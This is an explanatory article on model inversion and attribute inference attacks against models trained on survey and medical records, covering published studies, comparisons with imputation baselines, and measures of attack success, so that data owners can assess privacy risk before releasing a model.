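# Model inversion attacks on tabular and recommender system data

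## What a model inversion attack on personal records is

A model inversion attack uses a machine learning model trained on people's records to recover private information from a record. When the data is a table with one row per person, the attacker usually wants a single missing entry, such as a diagnosis, an income band or the answer to an embarrassing survey question. The attacker may be able to get it by sending the model ordinary inputs and reading its answers, without breaking into a database.

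The standard example comes from the General Social Survey (GSS), which collects the attitudes and circumstances of United States residents. One subset covers 51,020 people and 11 variables, including how happy each person's marriage is and their answer to the question "Have you watched X-rated movies in the last year?" Users of BigML, an online service for building and sharing models, have trained models on this data to predict marital happiness from the other answers. An attacker who knows how happy a respondent's marriage is, and all their other answers except the one about films, can query the model twice, once with the film answer set to "yes" and once with "no", and see which prediction better fits the known happiness. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) studied this case using the 20,314 people who had answered both the marriage and film questions,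 of whom 4,002 (19.7%) had said yes to the film question.

### The parts of the attack

An invented survey of ten people, much smaller than the GSS, is enough to define the terms. It includes names for convenience, but a real survey file would leave them out.

| Respondent | Age | Sex | Education | Marriage | X-rated film in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30–44 | woman | college | very happy | no |
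| Ben | 30–44 | man | college | less happy | yes |
| Carla | 45–60 | woman | school | very happy | no |
| Dev | 18–29 | man | college | less happy | yes |
| Edith | over 60 | woman | school | very happy | no |
| Femi | 45–60 | man | college | less happy | no |
| Greta | 30–44 | woman | school | less happy | no |
| Hugo | over 60 | man | school | very happy | no |
| Iris | 18–29 | woman | college | less happy | no |
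| Jonas | 45–60 | man | school | very happy | no |

Each row is a record. The marriage column is the label, the value the model learns to predict. The model under attack is the target model. The film column is the sensitive attribute, the field the attacker does not know and wants to infer. The other fields are the known attributes. In most published attacks these include the true label, so an attacker targeting Ben knows his age, sex and education, and that his marriage is less than very happy.

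Eight of the ten people answered "no" and two answered "yes". These frequencies, which ignore every other column, are the marginal distribution of the film attribute. For an attacker looking for "yes", the base rate is 20%, close to the figure in the real survey.

Many models return a predicted label with a confidence score, the probability the model assigns to that label. Suppose the attacker submits Ben's details with the film answer set to "yes" and gets back "less happy" with a score of 0.65, then submits them with "no" and gets "very happy" with 0.55. Only the "yes" version matches what the attacker knows about Ben's marriage. This is evidence about Ben's answer, but far from proof, because the model makes mistakes. Its confusion matrix shows how often by giving, for each true label, the share of records that receive each predicted label. If the model gets four of the five very happy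 people right and three of the five less happy ones, the matrix has 0.8 and 0.2 in the "very happy" row and 0.4 and 0.6 in the "less happy" row.

With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the attacker also has the model's internals, such as the weights of a neural network or the branches of a decision tree. BigML lets the owner of a model choose between the two when publishing it.

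### Where the idea came from

The name "model inversion" comes from a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little risks a stroke, and too much risks uncontrolled bleeding. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain part of the difference, so medical researchers build models that predict a patient's dose from genes, demographics and clinical history. They often publish the model but keep the patient data private. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked whether someone could work out a patient's genes from the model alone.

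They fitted a linear regression to 2,644 patients and held out another 853. Their attacker had black-box access to the model and knew the patient's actual stable dose, the marginal distributions, some information about the size of the model's errors, and either basic demographics (age, race, height and weight) or everything in the record except the genes. The attacker fills in the record with each possible genotype, runs it through the model, and favours genotypes that are common and produce a dose near the real one.

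An attack on a model can reveal one attribute but not another. Guessing the most common VKORC1 variant for every patient is right 36% of the time. The attack was right about 58% of the time, some 5 points less than a model trained directly on the patient data to predict the variant. For CYP2C9, guessing the most common variant is right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor a model trained to predict the variant was more accurate than that.

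The comparison with the held-back patients matters just as much. The attack on VKORC1 was only about 3 points more accurate for patients in the training data than for the others. The gap was real, since it persisted on average over 100 repeated splits of the data, but most of the attacker's gain applied equally to patients who had contributed nothing to the model. (The same paper also simulated what dosing with a privacy-protected model would do to patients.)

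A year later Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, tried the earlier attack on two decision trees that other people had published on BigML. One was the marital happiness model, and the other predicted how people like their steak, using a survey by the news site FiveThirtyEight that had also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on their partner. The attack worked poorly on the GSS, where about 60% of its "yes" guesses were wrong, so the researchers designed another for attackers who can see inside the tree.

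They also attacked three face recognition models, which put names to photographs of 40 people. The attacker has a name but no photograph, so starts from a blank image and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the model's confidence in that name. Online workers who saw the images recovered from the simplest model picked the right person out of a line-up more than 80% of the time.

### Two attacks under one name

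The survey attack and the face attack were both published as "model inversion", and terminology has been inconsistent since. Mehnaz and colleagues call the survey attack "model inversion attribute inference" and the face attack "typical instance reconstruction". Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, reserve "model inversion" for the face attack. *SoK* (2025), a review of privacy-enhancing technologies, classifies attribute inference as a type of membership inference, though most other authors treat the two as separate attacks. "MIA" stands for model inversion in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) but for membership inference in many other papers, so a reader has to check what the attacker recovers.

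For tables, the clearer name is attribute inference, which means using the target model to infer a particular person's sensitive attribute. Reconstructing a typical member of a class makes little sense for a table unless the label is itself a person's identity. It worked on faces because each class was one person, and an average of seven photographs of the same man still looks like him. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) ran the face attack on a model that sorts pictures into classes such as airplanes and trucks, and it produced nothing recognisable. The same technique applied to the warfarin model would give an average of many patients' genomes. In the invented survey, it would give a typical "very happy" respondent who is a blend of Ana, Carla, Edith, Hugo and Jonas, which exposes none of them.

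The survey attack is just as hard to apply to images. An attacker can easily change one cell in a table, but hair colour is spread over many pixels and mixed in with everything else in the picture. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Class Attribute Inference Attacks*, add that it is unclear how an attacker would obtain a photograph with exactly one attribute missing.

The two attacks also need different tests, because people judge a reconstructed face by how closely it resembles the real one, while a guess about Ben's answer is either right or wrong.

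### Membership inference and re-identification

In membership inference, the attacker has a complete record and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. This can be harmful in itself. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who shows that Ben's record was in the training data learns his diagnosis, even if the table had no column for it.

An attacker can also use membership inference to infer an attribute, by trying each possible value for the missing attribute and testing which completed record looks like a training record. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) implemented this attack in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. They define an attacker's advantage as its success on training members beyond its success on the general population, and prove that any attacker with an advantage at attribute inference can gain one at membership inference.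 They found no similar result in the other direction, which suggests that attribute inference is harder.

Re-identification means linking an unnamed record to its owner. It is the classic danger of publishing the data itself, because a combination such as job, postcode and age may match only one person on an electoral roll. But a person's secret can be learned without re-identifying their record. Suppose someone obtains the invented survey without names and looks for a neighbour known to be a man with a school education and a very happy marriage. Two rows fit, Hugo's and Jonas's. The searcher cannot tell which is the neighbour's, but both have "no" for the film question, so the searcher still learns the neighbour's answer.

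A published model usually contains no such table of rows to search. In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues from this that European regulation is too strict, because it treats releasing a model as about as risky as releasing the data. The attacker does have more to do, but perhaps not much more, since the black-box attack on the GSS model needed two queries per person. Much of his case also concerns membership inference, which he regards as the obvious route to a person's attributes. He points out that if the training data is only a sample of the population, Ben can say that the matching record belongs to somebody else. This deniability offers little protection against the warfarin and survey attacks, which don't test for membership.

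### What to settle before a release

Several kinds of organisation face this decision. A statistics office may want to publish a model fitted to survey responses, and a hospital may want to share one that recommends doses. Firms sell predictions by the query. Operators of recommender systems expose something computed from their users' behaviour in every list of suggestions. A firm that sells queries can later decide to return less information, but a hospital that publishes its regression coefficients in a journal gives everyone permanent white-box access.

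An assessment of an attack must start with what the attacker knows. Mehnaz and colleagues set out the assumptions behind three black-box attacks on classifiers. The Fredrikson attack is the 2015 version of the warfarin method. Mehnaz and colleagues developed the other two, the confidence-score attack, which uses the model's confidence scores, and the label-only attack, which does not use them.

| What the attacker has | Fredrikson attack | Confidence-score attack | Label-only attack |
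|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted labels | yes | yes | yes |
| Confidence scores | no | yes | no |
| The person's known attributes, with the true label | yes | yes | yes |
| The possible values of the sensitive attribute | yes | yes | yes |
| Marginal distribution of the sensitive attribute | yes | no | no |
| Marginal distributions of the other attributes | yes | no | no |
| The model's confusion matrix | yes | no | indirectly |

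The "indirectly" in the last row understates what the label-only attacker needs, which is the true label of every record in the training data. Struppek and colleagues object that such assumptions are hard to meet in practice. Some of them seem easier to meet than that, since BigML showed marginal distributions and confusion matrices on the public pages of its black-box models, and medical papers routinely print summary statistics. The objection is stronger for the true label. Few outsiders know how happy a stranger's marriage is, though a spouse or a close friend might, and a pharmacist would know a warfarin dose. Jayaraman and Evans add an assumption that is missing from the table, about how many similar records the attacker already holds and whether they come from the same population as the training data.

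The model's output is easier to establish because the owner controls it. The owner may release only a label, a label with scores, an explanation of the prediction, or the entire model. The inventory should also cover anything else the owner publishes alongside these, such as error rates.

Researchers disagree about whose records must be at stake for an attack to count as a breach. Karl, for example, never answered the survey but has the same age, sex, education and marital status as Ben. A black-box attacker who sends the same inputs gets the same outputs and so makes the same guess about both men. If such guesses are right as often for people outside the training data, like Karl, as for people in it, like Ben, the attack is exploiting a general pattern, which is called population inference. If they are right more often for people in the training data, the model has retained something about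 their records, which is called memorisation. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* treats the general pattern as a fact about the world that no maker of a useful model can hide, and concentrates on the people in the training data. Jayaraman and Evans reply that a pattern can still harm Karl if the attacker could not have learned it without the model. Both positions are reasonable, but they call for different remedies. Deleting Ben's record before training may remove what the model memorised about him, but the attacker could still use the general pattern to make guesses about Karl.

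Model inversion can also expose people whose details are entered into the model once it is in use. *Robust Privacy* (2026) addresses this risk. For example, a new patient's recommended dose can hint at the patient's genes, regardless of whose data trained the model.

To tell these risks apart, the owner has to set aside people like Karl before training and test on them. Mehnaz and colleagues trained their GSS models on 15,235 records and kept 5,079 out for this purpose. An owner who has already trained on every available record must find comparable people elsewhere or train again.

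## Working out what could be guessed without the model

An attack can be right most of the time and still reveal nothing about the model. In the real General Social Survey, 80.3% of the respondents in the film example answered "no", so an attacker who guesses "no" for everyone is right about four times in five without querying the model. To see how much releasing the model would help an attacker, the owner needs a baseline, which is the score the attacker would get with the same background knowledge but no model.

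Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, reviewed prominent attacks on anonymised tables and found several problems that led to overstated risk. One was that some papers had no correct baseline for what ordinary statistical inference would achieve. Attacks on models raise the same problem, because the attacker usually knows a good deal about the person before querying the model.

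### Three baselines

The weakest attacker knows only which answer is most common. In the invented survey of ten people, that answer is "no", so guessing "no" for everyone is right for eight people but never identifies Ben and Dev, who said "yes".

An attacker who knows the marginal distribution can guess "yes" at random for one person in five. On average this gets only 6.8 of the ten right (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), which is worse than always guessing "no". But it produces some "yes" guesses, each with a 20% chance of being right. To improve on this, an attack meant to find the people who said "yes" must be right in more than 20% of its "yes" guesses.

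Imputation is stronger than either. Survey researchers have used it since the 1970s to fill gaps in their data, and traditionally nobody treated it as a privacy problem. The attacker uses complete records of other people to learn how the sensitive attribute varies with the other columns, then picks the value t with the highest probability given everything known about the target, Pr[t | known attributes].

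Suppose the attacker has a second, larger survey of different people that shows the same patterns as the ten. Two thirds of the college-educated men in it said "yes" to the film question, and nobody else did. The attacker looks up each target's sex and education and guesses "yes" for Ben, Dev and Femi and "no" for the other seven. Nine of the ten guesses are right, including two of the three "yes" guesses. Now suppose an attack on the target model also picks out Ben, Dev and Femi. Its "yes" guesses are right 67% of the time against a base rate of 20%, but the attacker could have made the same guesses without the model.

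Simple counting stops working when the attacker knows more columns. Ben is the only man in the table who is 30–44, college-educated and less than very happily married, and even a large survey has few people with the rarer combinations of traits. A serious imputer therefore trains a model on the outside records, so that guesses can draw on similar people when exact matches are missing. The quality of the guesses depends on the number of outside records and how closely the people in them resemble the targets.

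### Black-box attacks against imputation

Jayaraman and Evans made this comparison on two datasets they built from public files. Texas-100X has 925,128 patient records from 441 hospitals, and the target model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 has 1,676,013 records from the US Census Bureau's 2019 data, and the target model predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000 a year. Each target model was a neural network trained on 50,000 records. They trained another neural network for imputation, using records the target model had never seen.

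They first measured the accuracy of three black-box attacks: Yeom and colleagues' attack, a simpler version that picks whichever value makes the model most confident in the true label, and the confidence-score attack. They tried to infer gender and race in Census19, and gender and ethnicity in Texas-100X. In three of these four tests, none of the attacks did better than always guessing the most common value. The worst result was for race, which has seven possible values. Guessing the most common value was right for 78% of people, while the confidence-score attack was right for 6%, which is worse than picking one of the seven at random.

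The exception was gender in Census19, where the confidence-score attack was right 63% of the time, against 59% for imputation and 52% for guessing the most common value. Jayaraman and Evans write that imputation outperforms these attacks, without noting this exception. The comparison may have been slightly unfair to imputation, because their imputation formula uses a person's other attributes but not the label, which the attacks use. Whether someone earns over $90,000 is a clue to their gender, so some of the four-point gap could come from the label rather than the model. An owner who repeats the test should give the imputer everything the attacker knows about each person, including the label.

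Accuracy is also an average over everyone, but the people most at risk are often those with a rare value. Jayaraman and Evans therefore gave the attacker 10,000 candidates from the training data and asked for the 100 most likely to be Hispanic (Texas-100X) or Asian (Census19). They measured positive predictive value (PPV), the share of those 100 picks that were right. About 28% of the Texas patients are Hispanic, so random picks would have a PPV of about 0.28.

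| PPV for Hispanic ethnicity, Texas-100X | 5,000 outside records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Model's confidence alone | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Confidence multiplied by imputation | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Decision tree combining the two | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

With 5,000 outside records, access to the model added nothing. The decision tree could use both imputation and the model's confidence, but it learned to rely almost entirely on imputation. The contrast was greater for Census19, where imputation from 5,000 records had a PPV of 0.91 and the model's confidence had a PPV of 0.05, slightly below the 6% of people who are Asian.

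The picture changes for an attacker who knows little. Imputation from 50 records did worse than random picking, and adding the model's output raised the PPV to about 0.34. Jayaraman and Evans say that most such gains were within the margin of error, but on these Texas figures the multiplied version cleared their own threshold at both 500 and 50 records. The gain over random picking was still modest. (Their white-box attack gained a good deal more when outside data was scarce.)

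The 0.28 for the model's confidence alone is weaker evidence than it looks. The attack fills in "Hispanic" for every candidate and ranks them by the model's resulting confidence in the operation they actually had. It doesn't check whether the model would be just as confident with "not Hispanic", so it probably ranks patients largely by how predictable their operation is. A black-box attack that compared the two versions of each record might do better on this test.

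### Ideal and practical imputation

A real attacker may not have 5,000 records from the same population as the training data. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, call imputation from perfectly matched records "ideal" and imputation from anything else "practical". They argue that an outsider can do only practical imputation, so attacks should have to outperform it.

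The researchers tested the argument on Adult, a standard census dataset. In the training data, 52% of people had the sensitive value. The researchers gave the imputer between 100 and 5,000 outside records, which the attacks do not need, and lowered the share of these records with the sensitive value in steps from 50% to 10%. Imputation did better than the attacks when the share was close to the true 52%. At 20% and 10%, it did worse than both the confidence-score attack and the label-only attack, however many records it had.

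In a second experiment, the outside data matched the training data on average but not within each occupation. The correlation between the sensitive attribute and the label was −0.44 in the training data as a whole, but ranged from −0.17 to −0.55 across occupations. In the imputer's records, it was −0.44 in every occupation. Kabir and colleagues looked at the five occupations where the true correlation was stronger than average, and the attacks beat this imputer in the three where it was strongest.

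Their results for whole datasets are more mixed than the argument suggests.

| Share of guesses that were right | Census19 | Texas-100X | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-score attack | 62.6% | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Label-only attack | 61.2% | 61.5% | 70.6% |
| Ideal imputation | 65.4% | 59.3% | 74.5% |
| Practical imputation | 63.0% | 51.6% | 65.1% |

On Census19, even practical imputation did slightly better than the attacks. On Texas-100X, the attacks beat even ideal imputation. This is more serious because it means the attacks got information from the model that well-matched outside data did not provide. But for both datasets, the researchers had chosen training records to make the link between the sensitive attribute and the label vary between groups by set amounts. Real outside data could hardly match a pattern created this way. They did not do this with Adult, so it is better evidence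 about an ordinary release.

The mismatch in the first Adult experiment was also severe. If 20% of an attacker's records have the sensitive value but the true figure is 52%, the attacker can often look up the true figure and reweight the records to match. But reweighting would not fix the occupation-level errors in the second experiment, because few attackers could find figures that detailed.

Jayaraman and Evans had already seen imputation do worse under a more natural mismatch. When they drew the attacker's 5,000 records from the 266 Texas hospitals with the fewest patients, where 19% of patients are Hispanic, the PPV fell from 0.62 to 0.44. Records from the seven largest hospitals, where 30% are Hispanic, gave a PPV of 0.63. So the two groups largely agree about the facts but differ over which attacker to worry about.

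An owner should run both kinds of imputation. The ideal kind is easy for the owner, who can set aside real records before training and give them to the imputer. If an attack beats ideal imputation, the model reveals something that even a well-informed outsider would struggle to learn. If the attack beats only practical imputation, the risk depends on who could get matching data. Anyone can download the General Social Survey, so an attacker learns little new about the population from a model trained on it. A hospital that holds the only large collection of records on a rare disease can't dismiss the risk this way, because outsiders have no comparable data.

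### Testing people outside the training data

If an attack beats imputation, the model helped the attacker, but this doesn't show whether the help came from memorisation or population inference. To find out, the owner runs the same attack, with the same settings, on people like Karl who were not in the training data.

Call the attack's success rate on people in the training data *A-in*, its success rate on people outside it *A-out*, and the success rate of imputation *B*. The attacker's total gain from the model splits into two parts:

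A-in − B = (A-in − A-out) + (A-out − B)

The first bracket measures memorisation and the second measures population inference. With both controls in place, a test can come out in four ways.

| | Same success inside and outside the training data | More success inside |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack beats imputation** | The model taught the attacker a general pattern. People who never gave their data are equally exposed, and deleting individual records will not help much. | The model memorised something about its training records. If the attack also beats imputation on outsiders, it revealed a general pattern as well. |
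| **Attack does not beat imputation** | This attack gained nothing from the model. A stronger attack, or an attacker with less outside data, might still gain something. | The model memorised something, but the attack is too crude to profit from it. Combining it with imputation may turn the gap into a real gain. |

An owner who sees the attack do worse than imputation may stop there and miss the bottom right cell, where a negative second bracket in the formula hides a positive first one.

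In the warfarin study by Fredrikson and colleagues, the attack on the VKORC1 gene was about 22 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common variant. Roughly 3 of those points are due to memorisation, measured as the gap in accuracy between patients inside and outside the training data. The other 19 can't all be attributed to the model, because the attacker also knew each patient's race and age and might have guessed part of the answer from those. Always guessing the most common variant ignores that information, so it is too weak a baseline to show how much the model contributed.

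A gap of 3 points in a single test can easily be due to chance, so the owner should repeat the test on many random splits of the data, as the warfarin researchers did. The outsiders must also resemble the training population. If a hospital trains on last year's patients and tests on this year's, a change in who was admitted could look like memorisation.

Jayaraman and Evans conclude that being in the training data made no difference to a person's exposure. Their white-box attack had a PPV of 0.49 on Texas patients in the training data and 0.48 on others. But they had trained these models with differential privacy, which is designed to keep that gap small by adding random noise so that including or leaving out any one record barely changes the result. Even then, a version of the attack that multiplied its score by the imputer's had a PPV of 0.62 inside the training data and 0.55 outside. When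 they removed the most exposed records and retrained models that didn't use differential privacy, most of those people remained exposed, which is better support for their conclusion.

### Whether population inference is a privacy harm

If most of what attackers gain is population inference, how serious these attacks are depends largely on whether such inference counts as a privacy breach. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, argued in a 2016 blog post that it does not. Jayaraman and Evans summarise this view as holding that statistical inference is just science.

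*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) sets out the same position at more length. Medical studies established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a 40-year-old "Mr. S" smokes can infer that his risk is raised. The studies did not violate his privacy, since they ended before he was born. Bun and colleagues were responding to a paper that had predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters from their names and addresses. Its predictions were as accurate with census data protected by differential privacy as with the older data, so its authors doubted the protection. Bun and colleagues reply that such a prediction isn't really about the individual, because it changes if she moves across the country or changes her name.

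*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that if a privacy test compares what an attacker believes before and after a release, anything the attacker learns counts as a violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer.

Cormode (2010) makes the contrary case in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*. He starts from the statistician Tore Dalenius's definition, under which a release causes a disclosure if it lets someone determine a person's value more accurately than they could without it. He then shows how easily this happens even under differential privacy.

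His attack needs only counts. Suppose the publisher of the invented survey releases the number of people who gave each film answer, and how many of each group were men, had been to college, and so on. Karl, who never took part, is a college-educated man of 30–44 whose marriage is less than very happy. The attacker multiplies the share of people who gave an answer by the share of that group who have each of Karl's attributes:

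- "yes": 2/10 × 2/2 × 2/2 × 2/2 × 1/2 = 0.1
- "no": 8/10 × 3/8 × 3/8 × 3/8 × 2/8 ≈ 0.011

"Yes" comes out about nine times as likely. This method, naive Bayes, assumes the attributes are independent within each group. That assumption is rarely true, but the method often works well enough.

With ten people, enough noise to hide Ben would ruin the counts. Cormode used 30,718 people from Adult, where noise of a few units or a few dozen hides any individual but hardly affects totals in the thousands. As he added more noise, the guesses became less accurate only gradually. They were about as accurate for people he had held out as for people in the data. For around a quarter of the people, the classifier put more than 80% of its weight on one marital status, and such confident guesses reached 85% accuracy in some of his tests. Always guessing the most common marital status would be right for 45%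 of people.

Cormode accepts that none of this violates differential privacy, which concerns only what changes when one person joins or leaves the data, but argues that the attacker doesn't care whether the victim took part. He answers the objection that anyone could discover the same pattern independently by arguing that nobody would run a multimillion-dollar genetic study just to learn about a neighbour's genes, whereas an attacker can use the published statistics for free. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, likewise treat the exclusion of such inferences as an assumption of differential privacy, and study how much an attacker could learn because of it.

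Domingo-Ferrer is sceptical for a different reason. He argues that an attacker using membership inference can learn a person's attribute unequivocally only if the training data cover the whole population, which rules out deniability, and all the matching records share the same or a similar sensitive value. The second condition holds for Hugo and Jonas but fails for Ben, Dev and Femi, who gave different answers even though they match on sex, education and marriage. He adds that learning a general property of a dataset poses little risk to any individual, and concludes that burdensome defences such as differential privacy may often be unnecessary.

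He requires near certainty, which is too strict a standard for many of the harms people fear. A suspicious spouse or an insurer may act on a 67% chance when the base rate is 20%, even when the guess is wrong. His examples of general properties are also milder than Cormode's. They include whether a classifier's training images contained noise, which has no bearing on any particular person. But if a pattern links a private attribute to things that neighbours can see, an attacker can use it to guess that attribute for a named person.

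Much of the disagreement comes from comparing a release with different alternatives. Bun and colleagues ask what would change if one person's record were missing, which is the right question for someone deciding whether to answer a survey. Cormode asks what would change if nobody had released anything, which is closer to the choice a model's owner faces. That test alone would rule out most medical research, so the owner also has to ask whether the pattern is already public and whether publishing it does enough good to justify the guesses it allows. The link between warfarin doses and genes helps doctors avoid strokes and bleeding, but the public benefit of a model that links marital happiness to watching X-rated films is less clear.

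## Choosing a measure of attack success

The owner needs a way to score an attack before comparing it with imputation, or comparing its results inside and outside the training data. The ranking of attackers can depend on the score used.

Suppose 1,000 people took the film survey and 200 of them (20%) answered "yes". Three attackers guess everyone's answer. One always says "no" and another always says "yes". The third knows a little about the respondents. It says "yes" for 125 people and is right about 50 of them. Each attacker's guesses can be tabulated in a confusion matrix, separate from the target model's.

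| | Always "no" | Always "yes" | Modestly informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): guessed "yes", correctly | 0 | 200 | 50 |
| False positives (FP): guessed "yes", wrongly | 0 | 800 | 75 |
| True negatives (TN): guessed "no", correctly | 800 | 0 | 725 |
| False negatives (FN): guessed "no", wrongly | 200 | 0 | 150 |

The common measures combine these four counts in different ways.

| Measure | Formula | Always "no" | Always "yes" | Modestly informed |
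|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 80% | 20% | 77.5% |
| Precision (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 0%* | 20% | 40% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0% | 33% | 31% |
| G-mean | √(TP / (TP + FN) × TN / (TN + FP)) | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0* | 0* | 0.19 |

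*Strictly 0/0, which researchers usually count as zero.

When most people in a dataset answered "no", an attacker can achieve high accuracy by always guessing "no". This guess is right for 80.2% of the people whose General Social Survey (GSS) records Mehnaz and colleagues used to train their models, but it identifies none of the 3,017 who answered "yes". No attack on these models was more accurate. The closest was the Fredrikson attack on a neural network, which guessed "yes" for six people and was right about one.

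Precision and recall are each easy to inflate. An attacker gets perfect recall by saying "yes" about everyone, and perfect precision from a single correct "yes". F1 combines the two but ignores true negatives, so it can rank an attacker who always says "yes" slightly above an informed one. F1 also depends on which answer counts as positive. In the steak survey, 266 of 331 people drank alcohol. The Fredrikson attack guessed that all of them did and had an F1 of 89%. The label-only attack could tell some drinkers from non-drinkers, but its F1 was only 79%.

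Mehnaz and colleagues therefore recommend adding the G-mean and MCC, which are both zero for an attacker who gives the same answer for everyone. The G-mean is the geometric mean of the share of "yes" people and the share of "no" people that the attacker correctly identifies. But someone who tosses a coin for each person gets about half of each group right, for a G-mean of about 50%. This is higher than the informed attacker's 48%, because the G-mean penalises attackers who rarely answer "yes".

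MCC is the correlation between the guesses and the true answers, and runs from −1 to 1. Coin tossing scores about zero, so of these six measures MCC is the safest single summary of a yes/no attack. But it still describes performance over the whole group. A fourth attacker who works out five people's "yes" answers with certainty and guesses "no" for the other 995 has an MCC of only 0.14, below the informed attacker's 0.19, even though those five people's answers are fully exposed.

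### The attacker's most confident guesses

An attacker looking for people with a rare value doesn't have to guess about everyone. Jayaraman and Evans asked only for the 100 likeliest candidates, and the same test works for any number k:

PPV at k = (people in the top k who have the sensitive value) / k

The fourth attacker has a PPV of 100% at k = 5, so this measure picks up a threat that the others obscure.

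A very small k makes the measured PPV noisy. At k = 10, one wrong guess lowers it by 10 points, and even at k = 100, the measured PPV of an attack with a true PPV of 60% will typically be off by about 5 points by chance. A very large k forces the attacker to make bad guesses. About 2,800 of the 10,000 Texas candidates are Hispanic, so even a perfect attack would lose precision beyond k = 2,800. Plotting PPV over a range of k avoids relying on one arbitrary cut-off.

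PPV also depends heavily on the base rate. The informed attacker in the table finds 25% of the people who said "yes" and wrongly flags about 9% of those who said "no". The same attacker's PPV would be 73% in a test group where half the people had said "yes", and 5% if only 2% had. An owner who balances the test group for convenience can make a weak attack look alarming. The sensitive value should be about as common in the test group as among the people a real attacker would target, and the owner should report the base rate next to the PPV.

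### Attribute advantage and the gain over imputation

Yeom and colleagues define an attacker's advantage at attribute inference through a game:

1. Someone draws a training set at random from a population and trains the model on it.
2. A coin toss decides whether to pick a person from the training set or from the population as a whole.
3. The attacker receives the model, the person's known attributes, the size of the training set and the population's distribution, but not the result of the coin toss.
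4. The attacker guesses the sensitive attribute.

Attribute advantage = Pr[correct | person from the training set] − Pr[correct | person from the population]

In the notation of the previous section, the attacker's advantage is *A-in* − *A-out*, the part of the attacker's gain that comes from memorisation. An attacker who always guesses "no" has an advantage of about zero, because that guess works equally well in both groups.

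The gain over imputation is *A-in* − *B*. Two invented cases show how far the two measures can diverge.

| | Success on training records | Success on others | Imputation | Attribute advantage | Gain over imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic's dosing model for a rare disease | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0 points | 30 points |
| An overfitted model of a well-studied population | 80% | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 0 points |

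The clinic's model reveals a general pattern that no outsider had the data to find. The second model has memorised its records, but the attacker could have guessed just as well from public data.

Yeom and colleagues considered a version of the gain over imputation as an alternative definition, but preferred attribute advantage because they attribute general patterns to the population rather than to the model. The imputer in their alternative has perfect information about the population's distribution. No attack can beat it on outsiders, since a model trained on other people gives the attacker no further information about them. A case like the clinic's arises only when the imputer has less information, as real imputers do. Jayaraman and Evans use the gain over imputation rather than attribute advantage.

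An attacker can also raise attribute advantage by deliberately guessing wrong about people who seem to be outside the training data. Yeom and colleagues accept this, because an attacker who can recognise outsiders has already learned something private about who was in the training data. Attribute advantage is also an average, so a model that memorises ten records out of 10,000 and treats everyone else alike has an attribute advantage of at most 0.1 percentage points. Differential privacy limits attribute advantage but not population inference.

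### Correct attribution probability

Researchers in official statistics have a measure for published tables that gives each person a separate score, called correct attribution probability (CAP). The attacker knows some of a person's attributes, which together form the key. The attacker finds every published record with the same key, then picks one at random and copies its sensitive value. CAP is the chance that this guess is right:

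CAP for person j = (published records with j's key and j's true sensitive value) / (published records with j's key)

The published table can be real or synthetic data. The synthetic data library SDV includes a ready-made version, *CategoricalCAP*, which reverses the scale so that 1.0 means the best protection.

Suppose someone publishes the invented ten-person survey with the names removed, and the key is sex, education and marriage. Ben, Dev and Femi have the same key. Ben and Dev answered "yes" and Femi answered "no", so Ben and Dev each have a CAP of 2/3 and Femi has a CAP of 1/3. The other seven people match only records with their own answer, so they each have a CAP of 1. The average CAP is 0.87, compared with 0.68 for guessing at random from the marginal distribution.

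The individual scores behind the average change very differently. The table raises an attacker's chance of attributing "yes" to Ben from 20%, when guessing from the marginal distribution, to 67%. Hugo's score rises from 0.8 to 1, while Femi's falls from 0.8 to 0.33 because he resembles two people who gave the other answer. Femi's answer is therefore harder to guess correctly, but he is also more likely to be wrongly suspected.

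CAP becomes misleading when almost every record is unique. If the key also includes age, each record in the invented survey matches only itself, so everyone, including Femi, has a CAP of 1. This would happen even if the film answers were random. Excluding each person's own record leaves no matching records to compare with.

Synthetic data has the opposite problem. If no synthetic record has Ben's full key, his CAP is 0/0. Counting it as zero makes the release look safe, while dropping Ben from the average ignores him. An owner should therefore report how many people had a match and try keys of several sizes. Taub, Elliot and colleagues (2018) explored keys of three to six attributes in *Differential Correct Attribution Probability for Synthetic Data*. The smallest key was region, type of neighbourhood and housing tenure, and the largest added dwelling type, internet access and household size.

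The targeted variant, TCAP, considers only the guesses an attacker would be most confident about. It keeps the synthetic records whose key always comes with the same sensitive value, then checks that value against real people:

TCAP for synthetic record s = (real people with s's key and s's sensitive value) / (real people with s's key)

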